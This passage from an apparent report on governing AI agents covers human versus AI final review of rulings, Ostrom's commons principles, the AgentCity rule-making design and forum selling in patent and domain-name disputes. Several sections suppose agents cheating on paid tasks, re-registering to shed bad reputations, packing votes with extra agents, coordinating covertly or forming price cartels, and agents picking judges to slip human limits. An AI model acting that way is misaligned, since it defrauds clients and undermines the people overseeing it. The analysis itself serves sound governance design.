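Joining small claims would help. If an agent makes the same $4 mistake 10,000 times, $40,000 is at stake, and one human hearing could settle the question for everyone. But many companies' terms require customers to arbitrate individually and give up class actions. Law firms have responded by filing thousands of nearly identical claims at once. Goodwin's *Forces of Law 2026* (2025) says this is straining the arbitration system. AI agents could file even more, so tiered review needs a procedure for grouping claims as well as a price list.

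### Should a human go last?

Software could also choose which cases people see. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which letting the AI decide alone when it was confident enough, and involving people otherwise, came close to the best results. A forum would have to be more careful than a fact-checker, because a party who can fool the AI may also be able to make it confident.

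Another result they cite suggests that accuracy alone may not justify giving people the last word. In a model by Zhong, each reviewer corrects some errors and introduces others, and the reviewer with the highest ratio of correction rate to rate of new errors should go last. Suppose 20% of initial rulings are wrong. A human reviewer corrects half of the wrong ones and makes 5% of the right ones wrong, a ratio of 10. An AI reviewer corrects 60% and makes 2% wrong, a ratio of 30. If both review the rulings, about 9% of final rulings are wrong when the human goes last, compared with about 7% when the AI does.

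Hadfield and Koh expect people to be the better final reviewers for now, but think this could change. Once AI becomes the better reviewer, defenders of human courts and arbitrators will have to argue that accountability is worth some extra mistakes. In this example, keeping humans in charge would mean two more wrong rulings in every hundred. That could be reasonable for evictions or dismissals from a job, but it is hard to defend for disputes over printer ink.

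Human judges can also be biased, careless or captured by the people they judge. Law360's *Justices Asked To Clarify Arbitrator Bias Vacatur Rule* describes a petition asking the US Supreme Court to consider an award in favour of a nursing home. The arbitrator had not disclosed an earlier censure over improper campaign contributions.

Defenders answer that when a human decides badly, people can identify who was responsible and challenge the decision. The clinic in Quebec could name the arbitrator, show a judge the fake citations and get a new hearing. Public judges also have less reason to please whoever files the case, because their work doesn't depend on being chosen in contracts. Private arbitrators' work does, so this second argument is weaker for the AAA than for a court.

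The clinic was also lucky that the mistakes were so obvious. After the ruling, Simson (2026) asked in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such glaring errors. Better tools will invent fewer citations, so awards will be more reliable, but it will be harder to tell whether the arbitrator who signed an award decided the case. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI. Unless the parties or a court can demand to see that record, an arbitrator could approve an AI's draft unread, and the award would look the same as one the arbitrator had decided.

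## The case for letting agents write rules within human limits

A human arbitrator who signs an AI's draft without reading it adds little control, and paying one to read every file is too expensive for small disputes. In a fourth view of AI agents and forums, people would focus on fewer and larger decisions. They would write the basic rules and judge serious violations, while the agents would write the everyday rules, such as who checks a finished job or how much a seller owes for a late delivery.

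The idea comes from research on people who share a commons, a resource that many use and any of them can deplete. Until the 1980s, many scholars assumed that users would ruin a commons unless the government controlled it or somebody owned it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, described groups that had managed without either, including Swiss villages that shared alpine meadows and Spanish farmers who shared canals. Their rules differed a lot, but she found seven features that all the lasting systems had, and an eighth in the larger ones:

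1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users take is related to what they contribute.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
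7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. Small groups sit inside larger ones, and each level has its own rules.

### From a water turn to a fine

Farmers around Valencia get little rain and depend on canals. On 29 May 1435, 84 irrigators from two of the canals met in a monastery and wrote down who had a right to water, who would maintain the canals, how they would elect officials and what fines rule-breakers would pay.

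In an ordinary dry season, water reaches the farms along a channel in a fixed order. When a farmer's turn comes, he opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need, as long as he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, officials limit how long each farmer may take water and give priority to the crops that need it most.

This rule makes cheating easy to spot. The next farmer in line is usually working nearby, and he loses water if the one ahead of him takes too long. Guards called ditch-riders also patrol the canal. They answer to an official called the syndic. The farmers elect him every two or three years, and he must farm land on the canal himself.

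A farmer can take a complaint about a neighbour, a ditch-rider or the syndic to the water court, which meets on Thursdays outside Valencia's cathedral. The judges are the syndics of seven canals, and the one whose canal is involved does not judge the case. There are no lawyers, anyone can watch, and the court rules immediately. It still meets, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Elinor Ostrom did not solve the Tragedy of the Commons*, though the institute thinks this kind of self-government works only in some times and places.

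Records of fines survive from nearby Castellón, which had a very similar system. Officials imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards reported about two-thirds of the offences and farmers the rest. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in all, compared with about 200 recorded thefts. That is a rate of 0.8%. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only 3.2%.

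The fines were usually a few pennies, although the officials could have charged much more. They considered the seriousness of the offence, the state of the economy and probably what the farmer could afford. Ostrom argues that people keep obeying rules when they can see that most others do, so a small public penalty is often enough. If a normally honest farmer stole water once to save his crops, a harsh penalty could turn him against the whole system.

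Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *Las huertas valencianas*, compared Ostrom's account of these canals and two earlier accounts with newer research, and called for an update. Ostrom chose her long-lived cases because they had lasted, so they can't show how often self-government fails. She covered failures separately, including fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka. She also called her list of principles speculative.

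Ostrom's closest example of users writing rules within limits set by others comes from Los Angeles. Landowners there were pumping groundwater faster than rain replaced it, and seawater threatened to ruin the basins. California's courts had already held that landowners above the same basin must share a shortage proportionately. In three basins, the pumpers used lawsuits, negotiated settlements of their water rights and set up special public districts. Ostrom did her fieldwork there in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In the 1980s, one of her students, William Blomquist, found that the pumpers' institutions were still operating and the basins were in much better condition.

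### Talk, penalties and 77 cases

In field cases, it is hard to separate the effect of agreeing on a rule from the effect of punishing people who break it. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tried to separate them in laboratory experiments with a shared resource. Some groups could talk, once or repeatedly, but not punish anyone. Others could punish one another repeatedly but not talk. A third set talked once and could then punish one another repeatedly. No outside authority enforced what they agreed.

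Ruan and Zhang, whose proposal for AI agents builds on this research, report that groups in Ostrom's experiments achieved 37% of the possible efficiency without communication and 97–100% with repeated communication and penalties they had chosen themselves. These figures come from a later book on the wider research programme. They don't show how much of the gain came from the penalties, because the groups that chose penalties also communicated repeatedly.

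Penalties may do very little to increase cooperation. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes a later experiment in which costs and benefits did not rise in a straight line, which is more realistic. Letting people punish one another did not increase cooperation or the yield from the resource, whether or not they could also make informal agreements. The agreements helped significantly more. The effect of talking may also depend on details of the set-up. In *Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource*, Buckley, Mestelman and Muller (2014) compared groups with and without non-binding communication in three environments, and they suspect that the way the sessions framed the problem explains the differences they found. The advantage of agreements over punishment is a problem for anyone designing rules for AI agents, because penalties are easier to program than a sense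 of having agreed to something.

The largest test of the eight principles is *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), which rated 91 studies from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical studies averaged 2.33, so much of the criticism came from argument rather than field evidence.

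They also coded 77 individual cases for whether the community had managed its resource successfully and which principles it followed, splitting each of three principles in two. The table shows how many successful and failed cases had each feature, out of those with enough information to tell.

| Feature | Successful cases with it | Failed cases with it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear group of users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
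| Clear limits to the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors answer to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated penalties | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap way to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
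| Government accepts users' rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Layers of organisation | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

The evidence is strongest for monitors who answer to the users. It is weakest for layers of organisation, the only feature whose link with success missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, though Cox and colleagues still consider it moderately well supported. The evidence for government acceptance, clear limits to the resource and graduated penalties is not much stronger.

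The last two rows matter most for the idea of human limits because they concern how a group fits in with the authorities above it. Government acceptance and layers of organisation were each present in 13 of 20 failed cases, so neither is enough on its own to make a group govern itself well.

None of these links proves cause and effect. In one study of Indian forests that Cox and colleagues discuss, those with guards were in worse condition than those without, apparently because villages hired guards once their forests were in trouble.

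### Agents legislate, software executes, people judge

AgentCity is Ruan and Zhang's design for applying these ideas to AI agents with many different owners. It is meant to address the worry that such agents plan, do and evaluate their work where no outsider can see, and it would run on a public blockchain. The agents would make working rules, fixed software would carry them out, and people would judge violations.

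The rules are smart contracts in three tiers. The top tier sets out the economy's purpose, its hard limits and who may take part. The middle tier contains procedures for voting, doing the work and judging disputes. People write these two tiers, and agents can't change them. The agents write only the bottom tier, which divides a project into tasks and sets each task's budget, deadline and quality standards.

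Suppose a client provides $40,000 to clean up 100 databases. One agent proposes paying a single agent $400 for each database. Another proposes paying $350 for the work and $50 for a second agent to check that the first hasn't merged the records of two different people named John Smith. Each proposal needs at least five sponsors. After up to three rounds of debate, the agents vote by ranking the proposals. Each agent has one vote, and at least 60% must take part. The winner is the proposal that beats the most others in head-to-head comparisons. Software then checks the winner against the limits that people set and rejects it if it would cost more than $40,000. An AI clerk fills in a standard contract, and a final check confirms that the contract matches what the agents approved.

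Agents then bid for the tasks. The winner must record a fingerprint of its work log before anyone evaluates the result, so it can't rewrite the log afterwards. Software can freeze an agent that behaves unusually, and people settle disputes about the quality of the work.

Each agent has a registered owner, who also owns anything the agent creates. If a firm's agent creates a helper and the helper ruins a database, the firm can lose the deposit it left when it registered. A panel of at least five people can impose such penalties, freeze agents or amend the top-tier rules. The panel keeps people in charge, but the same architecture could work with a different judge. In an earlier paper, Ruan sends disputes to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation run through votes and programs on a blockchain.

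AgentCity's agents have less self-government than Valencia's irrigators, because they can't change their procedures, set their fines or elect their judges, as the irrigators could. A Valencian judge has to farm land on one of the canals, whereas AgentCity excludes adjudicators linked to a participating agent. That should make its judges more neutral, but it gives up monitors who answer to the users, the feature with the best support in Cox and colleagues' review. There is a good reason for this, since agents that could choose their own judges could also escape the human limits.

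Fixed software also leaves less room for judgment. Ostrom describes a village guard in Japan who found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles in a shared forest before the official opening day. They needed the poles to save their vegetables and thought the headman had chosen the wrong date. Their fine was a donation to the village school. AgentCity's software would block work that broke a contract's conditions, even for a good reason, until the agents passed a new rule or the human panel stepped in.

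A more serious weakness is that the automatic check on new rules does not test for harm to outsiders. It covers the budget, whether agents have the necessary skills, whether the three branches stay separate and whether the tasks fit together. The price ceiling that the furniture makers' agents agreed on in the plywood example could pass all four tests. Those agents already had a clear membership, a way to monitor one another and a penalty for cheating, so Ostrom's principles can stabilise a cartel as easily as a village. People would have to write a ban on such agreements into the top tier, and either the software or the panel would have to detect violations.

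### The planned experiment

Ruan and Zhang planned to test AgentCity with 200 simulated agents, 60% of them cooperative, 25% self-interested and 15% hostile. Over 200 rounds, the agents would share a pool of money and try to complete ten projects. The test would run ten times under each of four set-ups: no rules, rules that exist only in the agents' instructions, rules that agents write and contracts enforce, and the full system with financial incentives and judging. Halfway through each run, 15 hostile agents would join, 20 with good reputations would leave, and one finished project would fail an audit.

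They predicted that the full system would complete more than 80% of the projects and the set-up without rules fewer than 40%. They also said in advance what would count against them, such as the full system completing fewer than half. But the April 2026 version of their paper reports no results. It says the experiments are in progress and mentions only a pilot with five agents and mock contracts. (Other researchers have had AI agents govern a simulated fishery, with results that a later section covers.)

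Ruan and Zhang cite research in which people obeyed rules they had made themselves more than identical rules imposed by others. Even if every prediction came true, though, their experiment couldn't show whether any benefit came from agents writing the rules themselves or only from enforcement, because none of its four set-ups has contracts enforce working rules written by people. The experiment also replaces the human judges with a program that follows fixed rules, which Ruan and Zhang acknowledge makes the judging more consistent than it would be in practice.

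### Are trading agents anything like irrigators?

The people in Ostrom's lasting cases farmed the same land year after year and expected their children to inherit it. A farmer known for stealing water had to keep living among the people he had stolen from. Political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that this "community of mutually vulnerable actors" explains why such groups can follow the eight principles. A trading agent, by contrast, may deal with a stranger once, then vanish or reappear under a new name. Its owner may be on another continent and never learn what it did.

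Markets seem to make self-government harder for people too. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 48 irrigation communities in southern India, which found less cooperation in those with closer links to towns and markets. Coral reef fisheries in Papua New Guinea showed signs of more overfishing near markets. People who can earn a living elsewhere have less to lose when the commons fails. An agent that can trade on a hundred platforms always has somewhere else to go, so it too has less to lose when one platform fails.

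Membership may not need to be completely stable, though. Herders in the Sahel share overlapping grazing zones and negotiate access as they go, and some researchers think Ostrom's first principle is too rigid for them. Some agents also share resources that, like a canal, can be used in turns. If ten firms' agents take turns on one computing cluster, the next agent in the queue can immediately notice when the one before it exceeds its time. Monitoring would then take almost no extra effort, as in Valencia.

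For agents that are strangers, Ruan and Zhang rely on substitutes. The public record shows which services worked on a task, but not what happened inside them. Registered owners replace lasting neighbours, and deposits make leaving expensive. As with the plywood cartel, a deposit deters cheating if the expected loss exceeds the profit from cheating, but here a cheat may lose only part of the deposit.

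In the $400 database job, a seller gains an extra $300 by taking the money and doing nothing. If the system catches 80% of cheats and confiscates the whole deposit, then to deter this the deposit must exceed $375, nearly the price of the job. If a first offence costs only a tenth of the deposit, the deposit must exceed $3,750. Small fines worked in Castellón because the offender would still be there the following week. AgentCity's penalties are also supposed to start small, with a warning, as Ostrom's principles suggest, but a seller that disappeared after its first offence would lose nothing.

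Reputation also discourages agents from leaving if they have behaved well. AgentCity scores bids 60% on quality and 40% on price, and it measures quality by multiplying an agent's reputation by how well its skills fit the task. An ideally skilled agent with a reputation of 0.9 that bids $360 on a $400 task scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A new agent with the same skills starts with a reputation of 0.5 and would have to bid $120 to match that score. The work costs $300, so an honest newcomer would lose $180 on the job. A cheat whose reputation has fallen to 0.2 would be better off registering again, because its reputation would return to 0.5.

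The owner register is supposed to prevent this by letting the panel freeze everything one owner has. That works only if the register links a new company to the person behind the old one. The same problem affects voting. If 100 agents each have a vote, an owner who registers 101 more controls the majority. If each registration required a $50 deposit, the owner would tie up $5,050 and get it back if nobody noticed. AgentCity checks for agents whose rankings are suspiciously similar, but Ruan and Zhang concede that a group coordinating only on important votes might never be caught. Honest agents that run on the same AI model might also rank proposals alike and appear to be coordinating.

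The human adjudicators also need protection from bribery. Ruan and Zhang have them put up deposits that together equal the value of the project. With seven adjudicators and a $70,000 project, each deposits $10,000, and bribing the five needed for a two-thirds majority would cost at least $50,000. Ruan and Zhang call bribery irrational at that price. That is true for someone who stands to gain $35,000, but not for someone who could take the whole $70,000.

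With the default settings, the system's treasury would take in about $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so the people in charge would have to raise fees or cut payments. Ruan and Zhang also say that no defence remains if the panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile.

Their substitutes would be easier to trust among a few dozen firms that already know one another, such as the members of a trade association whose agents share a computing cluster. The association could check who owns each agent, and a firm expelled for cheating couldn't easily return under another name. AgentCity is meant for the open internet, where participants are strangers and the register and the deposits would have to establish who owns each agent and keep cheats from returning.

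## Does a forum favour the side that picks it? Evidence from patents and domain names

AgentCity would exclude any adjudicator linked to an agent in the case. But a judge with no ties to either party can still have a reason to favour the one that decides where cases go, if the judge wants more cases. In *Forum Selling*, Klerman and Reilly (2016) use the title term for anything a court does to attract lawsuits. Some forum selling is useful, such as appointing expert judges to attract firms that choose a court together. They object only when one side chooses the court alone, because courts then compete to please that side. Their evidence concerns human litigants and judges, so it can only suggest what to look for with AI agents.

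### How East Texas drew patent owners

From about 1990 to 2017, the owner of a US patent could sue a company in nearly any federal district where the company sold its products, because Congress had loosened the rules on venue, which determine which district can hear a case. The Eastern District of Texas has no big city or technology industry, and in 2003 it still wasn't among the ten busiest districts for patent suits. By 2007 it was first, with 13% of the country's patent suits. Its share reached 28% in 2014 and, according to Managing IP's *Patent litigation cools in the Eastern District of Texas* (2016), 44.2% in 2015.

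The judges wanted patent cases. T. John Ward, who joined the court in 1999, said openly that he had sought them out and enjoyed the intellectual challenge. Klerman and Reilly argue that he and his colleagues attracted patent owners mainly through the way they handled procedure.

The most important example is summary judgment, which lets a judge end a case before trial if the important facts aren't in dispute. Patent owners win over 60% of trials but only 29% of summary judgments, so they benefit from a court that rarely grants summary judgment. In East Texas, parties needed permission to ask for summary judgment in patent cases, but not in other cases.

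Patent owners could also choose their judge. The court's electronic filing system let them pick a town from a drop-down menu, and a public order listed which judges heard that town's cases. Under the 2009 order, Ward received every patent case filed in Marshall. The judges let owners sue many unrelated companies in one case, and those defendants often had to share a single brief. The judges also made defendants hand over all relevant documents early and without a request, which costs a company with products and engineers far more than a firm that only owns patents.

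| Measure | East Texas | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved patent cases that ended in summary judgment, 2000 to mid-2015 | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| Average defendants per patent case, 2010 | 13 | 3.5 to 3.9 in three other busy districts |
| Successful motions to move the case, 1991–2010 | 34.5% | Over 50% in other major districts |
| Successful motions to pause while the patent office re-examines the patent | About a third | Over half |
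| Jury trials won by the patent owner | 72% | 61% |

Higher courts had trouble stopping this, because they usually defer to trial judges on how to manage a case, and most cases settle before anyone can appeal. Over several years starting in December 2008, the appeals court for patents ordered the district ten times to transfer cases, but the district's transfer rate still fell from 9% to 5%. In 2011 Congress barred patent owners from suing unrelated companies together, and the district's judges responded by merging the separate suits for everything before trial.

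By then many local people depended on the lawsuits. After Texas limited injury claims, lawyers who had relied on them moved into patent work. One hotel manager said the law firms in a single patent case had supplied 90% of the hotel's business for a month. Samsung, a frequent defendant, funded scholarships for local students and sponsored an outdoor ice rink opposite the Marshall courthouse. Ward's son practised patent law in the district, and Ward joined his son's firm after leaving the bench. Klerman and Reilly doubt that the judges foresaw these benefits when they first sought patent cases, and think the incentives may have influenced them unconsciously.

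### Bias, speed or the mix of cases

The court's defenders say it attracted patent owners by being fast and expert. It was fairly fast at first. Between 2000 and 2007, its median patent case took 1.8 years to reach trial, compared with an average of 2.1 years in other busy districts. As its caseload grew, the median rose to 2.3 years and the court fell to eleventh in speed, yet its share of the country's suits kept growing. Expertise doesn't explain the early growth either, since the California courts had much more experience with patents at the time.

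Klerman and Reilly tested the defence by looking at suits brought by the other side. A company that expects a patent owner to sue can go first and ask a court to declare that it has done nothing wrong. If East Texas attracted patent owners because it was quick and knowledgeable, it should have attracted these companies too. In 2012 and 2013, companies filed 37 such suits that East Texas could clearly have heard, because the patent owners were based there, but they filed only two of them there. In the same two years, 25% of ordinary patent suits were filed in East Texas.

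This is strong evidence that the attraction was one-sided, but it doesn't show that the judges were the reason. The companies may have been avoiding local juries, who might side with a local patent owner. Klerman and Reilly reply that the two explanations are linked, because a judge who refuses summary judgment sends more cases to those juries. A sample of 37 suits can't separate the effect of the judges from that of the juries.

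The cases may also have differed. In 2013, East Texas received 38% of the suits brought by companies that own patents but don't make products, compared with 25% of all patent suits. If those suits tend to settle early, summary judgments would be rare even with neutral judges. But East Texas judges granted a smaller share of summary judgment motions, about 26% compared with 45% in Northern California. And if owners of weak patents favoured East Texas because it rarely granted summary judgment, neutral judges there should have granted a larger share of these motions than judges elsewhere. The mix of cases therefore probably hid some of the bias.

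Nobody assigned these suits at random, so this reasoning is only suggestive. Klerman and Reilly cite two studies of case outcomes, which reached different conclusions. One looked at final decisions and found that patent owners were not significantly more likely to win in East Texas. The other also counted refusals of summary judgment and found that patent owners were significantly more likely to win there. The second study is more informative, because a refusal pushes a defendant to settle even if no court ever declares a winner.

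### Venue limits and random assignment

In *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods* (2017), the Supreme Court narrowed patent owners' choice of court. An owner can now sue an American company for patent infringement only in the state where the company is incorporated, or in a district where it allegedly infringed and has an established place of business. Patent filings in East Texas dropped from 1,684 in 2016 to 332 in 2019, according to Haynes Boone (2020). Delaware, where many companies are incorporated, took the lead, with 19.9% of new cases in the first half of 2018 compared with 11.8% in East Texas (Managing IP, *Half-year data reveals how far Eastern District of Texas has fallen*, 2018).

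The ruling doesn't explain the whole decline, since filings in East Texas had already fallen from 2,550 in 2015 to those 1,684. It changed where owners could sue without changing how Texan judges ran their cases. The later drop therefore shows that free choice of venue had helped to concentrate the suits in East Texas, but it doesn't show what owners liked about the court.

A better test soon came from another Texas district, where Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became the only district judge in Waco in 2018. RPX's *Judge Gilstrap Was Still on Top in 2025* (2026) describes how he openly sought patent cases through outreach and new rules. A patent owner who filed in Waco was certain to get him. After three years he was receiving nearly 25% of all new patent suits in the country, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Albright’s Exit to Reverberate Among Texas Patent Cases* (2026).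 In 2022 the district ordered that Waco's new patent suits go at random to about a dozen judges, including Albright. *Judge Gilstrap Again the King of Patent Litigation* (Curriden, 2025) reports that his new cases fell from more than 700 in 2022 to 124 in 2024.

The order removed only the certainty of getting Albright and left Waco's juries and the venue rules unchanged, so many patent owners must have been filing there because of him. It is still unclear whether they wanted favourable treatment or his skill, because filings would have fallen either way. A former clerk of Albright's told Bloomberg Law that defence lawyers targeted the judge because he was fair, fast and efficient.

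Klerman and Reilly had expected random assignment to achieve little, since the districts that compete for patent cases usually have few judges, most of whom want the cases. It worked better than that in West Texas, probably because the pool of judges was large and many of them weren't trying to attract patent owners. But Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) describes the owners moving to another Texas court and overloading it, rather than spreading out across the country.

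East Texas again receives the most patent suits. It received 1,245 (27%) of the 4,547 filed in 2025, and West Texas received 531 (12%), according to The Global Legal Post's *US district court patent filings hit 10-year high in 2025* (2026). Judge Rodney Gilstrap, who took over from Ward, alone received 19% of the country's new patent suits. *TC Heartland* can't prevent this, because companies with a substantial presence in East Texas can still be sued there, as Finnegan's *East Texas Reclaims Its Patent Crown* (2026) explains. Each remedy worked on the court it targeted, but patent owners then moved to the next court open to them.

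*Forum Selling Abroad* finds a pattern similar to the one in Texas among German judges in patent and press cases, who seem to compete for lawsuits, mostly by reading procedural rules in the plaintiff's favour. Patent plaintiffs in Germany also have an almost completely free choice of court.

### Domain names and their private judges

Patent judges receive a salary however many cases they hear. The private bodies that decide domain-name disputes depend on fees, so they are more like the forums that AI agents might use.

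If somebody registers a web address containing a company's brand, hoping to sell it to the company, the company can file a complaint under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP). Trademark owners have used the policy in over 125,000 cases since it began in 1999 (WIPO, 2025). The company pays the fee and picks a dispute-resolution provider from an approved list. The provider normally appoints one panelist, though either side can ask for three. Registrants agree to this system when they register an address, but Klerman and Reilly still treat the choice as one-sided, because registrants can't refuse the system and have no say in which provider the company picks.

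Geist (2001), in *Fair.com?*, examined all 3,094 decisions up to July 2001 and concluded that the system might be biased towards trademark owners. In his summary, Geist (2001), in *ICANN domain name dispute process appears biased*, reports that complainants won 83% of cases before a single panelist and 60% before three. He put this down to the providers' control over who sits alone. (How parties and providers choose individual arbitrators is a subject for the next section.)

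However, single panelists and panels of three hear different kinds of cases. A registrant who asks for three panelists and helps pay for them is contesting the complaint, while many registrants in single-panelist cases never answer it. *Success by Default* (Mueller, 2014) found that the registrant's ability to defend the case was the most important factor in the outcome. Geist's comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap is due to bias.

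Comparing providers is a more direct test of forum selling. Klerman later analysed the UDRP's first 18 months, and the table uses his figures from *Forum Selling and Domain-Name Disputes* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). Changes are shown in brackets, in percentage points or days.

| Provider | Share of cases | Complainant wins | Days to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | 60.4% (+11.4) | 80.0% (−2.7) | 56 (+19.8) |
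| National Arbitration Forum (NAF) | 32.7% (−9.3) | 81.1% (+10.0) | 38 (+2.9) |
| eResolution | 6.3% (−3.1) | 60.1% (−16.2) | 48 (−0.5) |

The two providers that ruled for complainants about 80% of the time got 93% of the cases. eResolution, which did so 60% of the time, went out of business in less than two years. NAF seems to have understood what its customers wanted. Ten of the eleven press releases it sent out in mid-2001 publicised victories for trademark owners.

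Speed explains the number of cases poorly, since WIPO was the slowest provider and had the most cases. WIPO also became much slower and was still the only provider whose share of cases grew. Klerman calls this flatly inconsistent with the idea that speed was the key factor. But the changes don't fit forum selling well either. NAF became much friendlier to complainants and its share fell by nine percentage points, while WIPO became slightly less friendly and its share rose by eleven. Only eResolution moved as the theory predicts. Complainants may have relied on reputations that changed slowly, but three providers are too few to tell.

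In a more sophisticated statistical study published in 2005, Jay Kesan and Andres Gallo concluded that efficiency mattered most to a provider's success. Klerman and Reilly reply that the study covered a longer period, during which the system may have improved, and that its monthly data may miss choices based on long-term reputation. They admit that someone still needs to reconcile its findings with the simpler figures.

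Differences in the cases could in principle explain the whole gap. Suppose all three providers ruled identically, with complainants winning 95% of undefended cases and 50% of defended ones. Complainants would then win 80% of all cases at a provider where 67% were undefended, and 60% at one where 22% were. It is hard to see what would cause such a large difference in case mix. Complainants who expected a defence had the most reason to avoid a strict provider, so eResolution should have received the easier cases. Comparing only defended cases would be a better test, and assigning cases to providers at random would be better still.

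WIPO and NAF still dominate, although there are now six providers. WIPO takes about two months on average to decide a case, while the much smaller Czech Arbitration Court takes about five weeks. Complainants now win roughly 95% of decided cases at the two big providers. Most of these complaints are probably justified. Isenberg (2025) reports that panels found that a complainant had abused the process in only 1.3% of decisions in the second quarter of 2025.

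A success rate this high makes bias hard to detect. Suppose 90% of cases are so clear that the complainant would win at any provider. In the remaining 10%, one provider rules for the complainant 80% of the time and another 40%. Complainants' overall success rates would be 98% and 94%, even though a registrant with a real defence would be three times as likely to win at the second provider.

### What carries over to AI agents

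These cases support the fairly narrow prediction that if one side's agent picks the forum, forums that want business have a reason to favour that side. In Texas and in the domain-name system, that was the side complaining, but it need not be. A forum picked by sellers' agents would have a reason to lean towards defendants, like the seller-friendly panel in the database example.

Even a few forums that favour the side that picks them can affect many disputes. Most federal judges never tried to attract patent suits, but a handful in small Texan towns ended up with nearly half of them. A seller's agent could name an online forum based anywhere, so one forum willing to favour sellers could serve an entire market.

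Until 1799, English judges took part of their pay from litigants' fees, so, like private forums, they earned more by hearing more cases. Between 1600 and 1799, plaintiffs could bring most cases in any of three courts. Klerman and Reilly describe how King's Bench, the court that did most to help plaintiffs, grew from a minor court into the dominant one. Adam Smith thought the competition had mostly been good because it made justice quicker.

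AI agents could strengthen the effect by comparing forums more closely than people do. Lawyers can already buy software that, according to its seller LexisNexis, shows what similar cases suggest about risk, timing and damages. With about 40 rulings from each of two forums, an analyst could be fairly confident that success rates of 80% and 60% differed by more than chance. Telling 84% from 80% would take about 740 rulings from each. A human lawyer might notice the 20-point gap from experience, but almost certainly not the 4-point gap. An agent that could search thousands of rulings could detect both, so a forum could attract cases by favouring the side that picks it, even if the bias were too small for people to notice.

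The buyer's agent could use the same rulings to reject the forum, but only if the forum publishes them. If it doesn't, a seller with 5,000 past disputes can still consult its own records, while a buyer with one dispute has none to consult. Raw success rates could also mislead either agent, since a high rate may mean that the forum gets easy cases rather than that it favours one side.

The Texan remedies suggest how to reduce the effect. A venue limit for agents might restrict sellers to forums that a regulator has approved, though it would have to cover every platform or sellers would move to one it didn't cover. Random assignment needs a pool that the side picking the forum doesn't control and that includes judges who aren't looking for business. The ADRP draft includes a random draw, but from a list compiled by one company.

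Klerman proposes that each side in a domain-name dispute strike the same number of providers from the list. With the three early providers, presumably the complainant would have struck eResolution and the registrant would have struck NAF, leaving WIPO, where complainants won 80% of the time. Striking would therefore have changed little at first, and it would help only if providers became more neutral to avoid being struck.

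To find out whether agents' forums behave like these, researchers would need to know who picked the forum in each dispute, which others were available, whether the other side defended the case, how long it took and who won. They could also adapt the test of the 37 patent suits, because many firms both buy and sell. If a firm's agents name a forum when selling but refuse it when buying, speed and expertise can't explain the choice. A platform could also send a random 2% of its disputes to a second forum. If it handled 50,000 disputes a year, that would give 1,000 cases, enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points in how often sellers win.

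## Does it help when both sides choose? Evidence from arbitration and commercial contracts

In the patent and domain-name cases one side picked the forum alone, so an obvious remedy is to give the other side a say. American securities arbitration has worked this way for decades. When an investor accuses a broker of fraud, or of trading too often to earn commissions, their contract almost always requires arbitration, and the investor and the firm choose the arbitrators together. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) examines 4,699 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. Everyone involved was human, but the study comes close to testing whether letting both sides choose is enough when only one of them knows the arbitrators.

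### Ten names and four strikes

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, keeps a roster of more than 7,000 arbitrators. Under the rules in force from 2007, a computer drew ten names at random for each seat on the panel. Each side could strike up to four names and ranked the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined rank got the seat. Panels for claims over $100,000 generally have three seats. Arbitrators earn about $1,200 or more for a typical case but are not paid for being on the roster.

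Suppose an investor and a firm each strike four names from a list of ten arbitrators, who would award the investor 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of her claim. If both sides know this, she strikes the four lowest and the firm strikes the four highest, which leaves the arbitrators who would award 50% and 60%. If only the firm knows, it still strikes the four highest, but she strikes at random. The award will then be anywhere from 10% to 60%, and will average 35% instead of 55%. Each side still has four strikes, but only the firm can use them to shift the expected award in its favor.

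To find out which of these possibilities is closer to reality, Egan and colleagues first measured each arbitrator's leaning. They took the award as a share of the claim and adjusted it for the allegations, the financial product, the size and complexity of the case, the adviser's record, the place and the year. They counted arbitrators as friendly to the industry if they consistently awarded less than others after these adjustments.

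Case features explained 19% of the variation in awards, and adding the arbitrators' identities raised this to 55%. Much of that increase arises because adding thousands of names to a statistical model improves its fit even when the names are irrelevant. When Egan and colleagues randomly reassigned arbitrators to cases in the data, the model still explained 37%. After they adjusted for this noise, an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry than average awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

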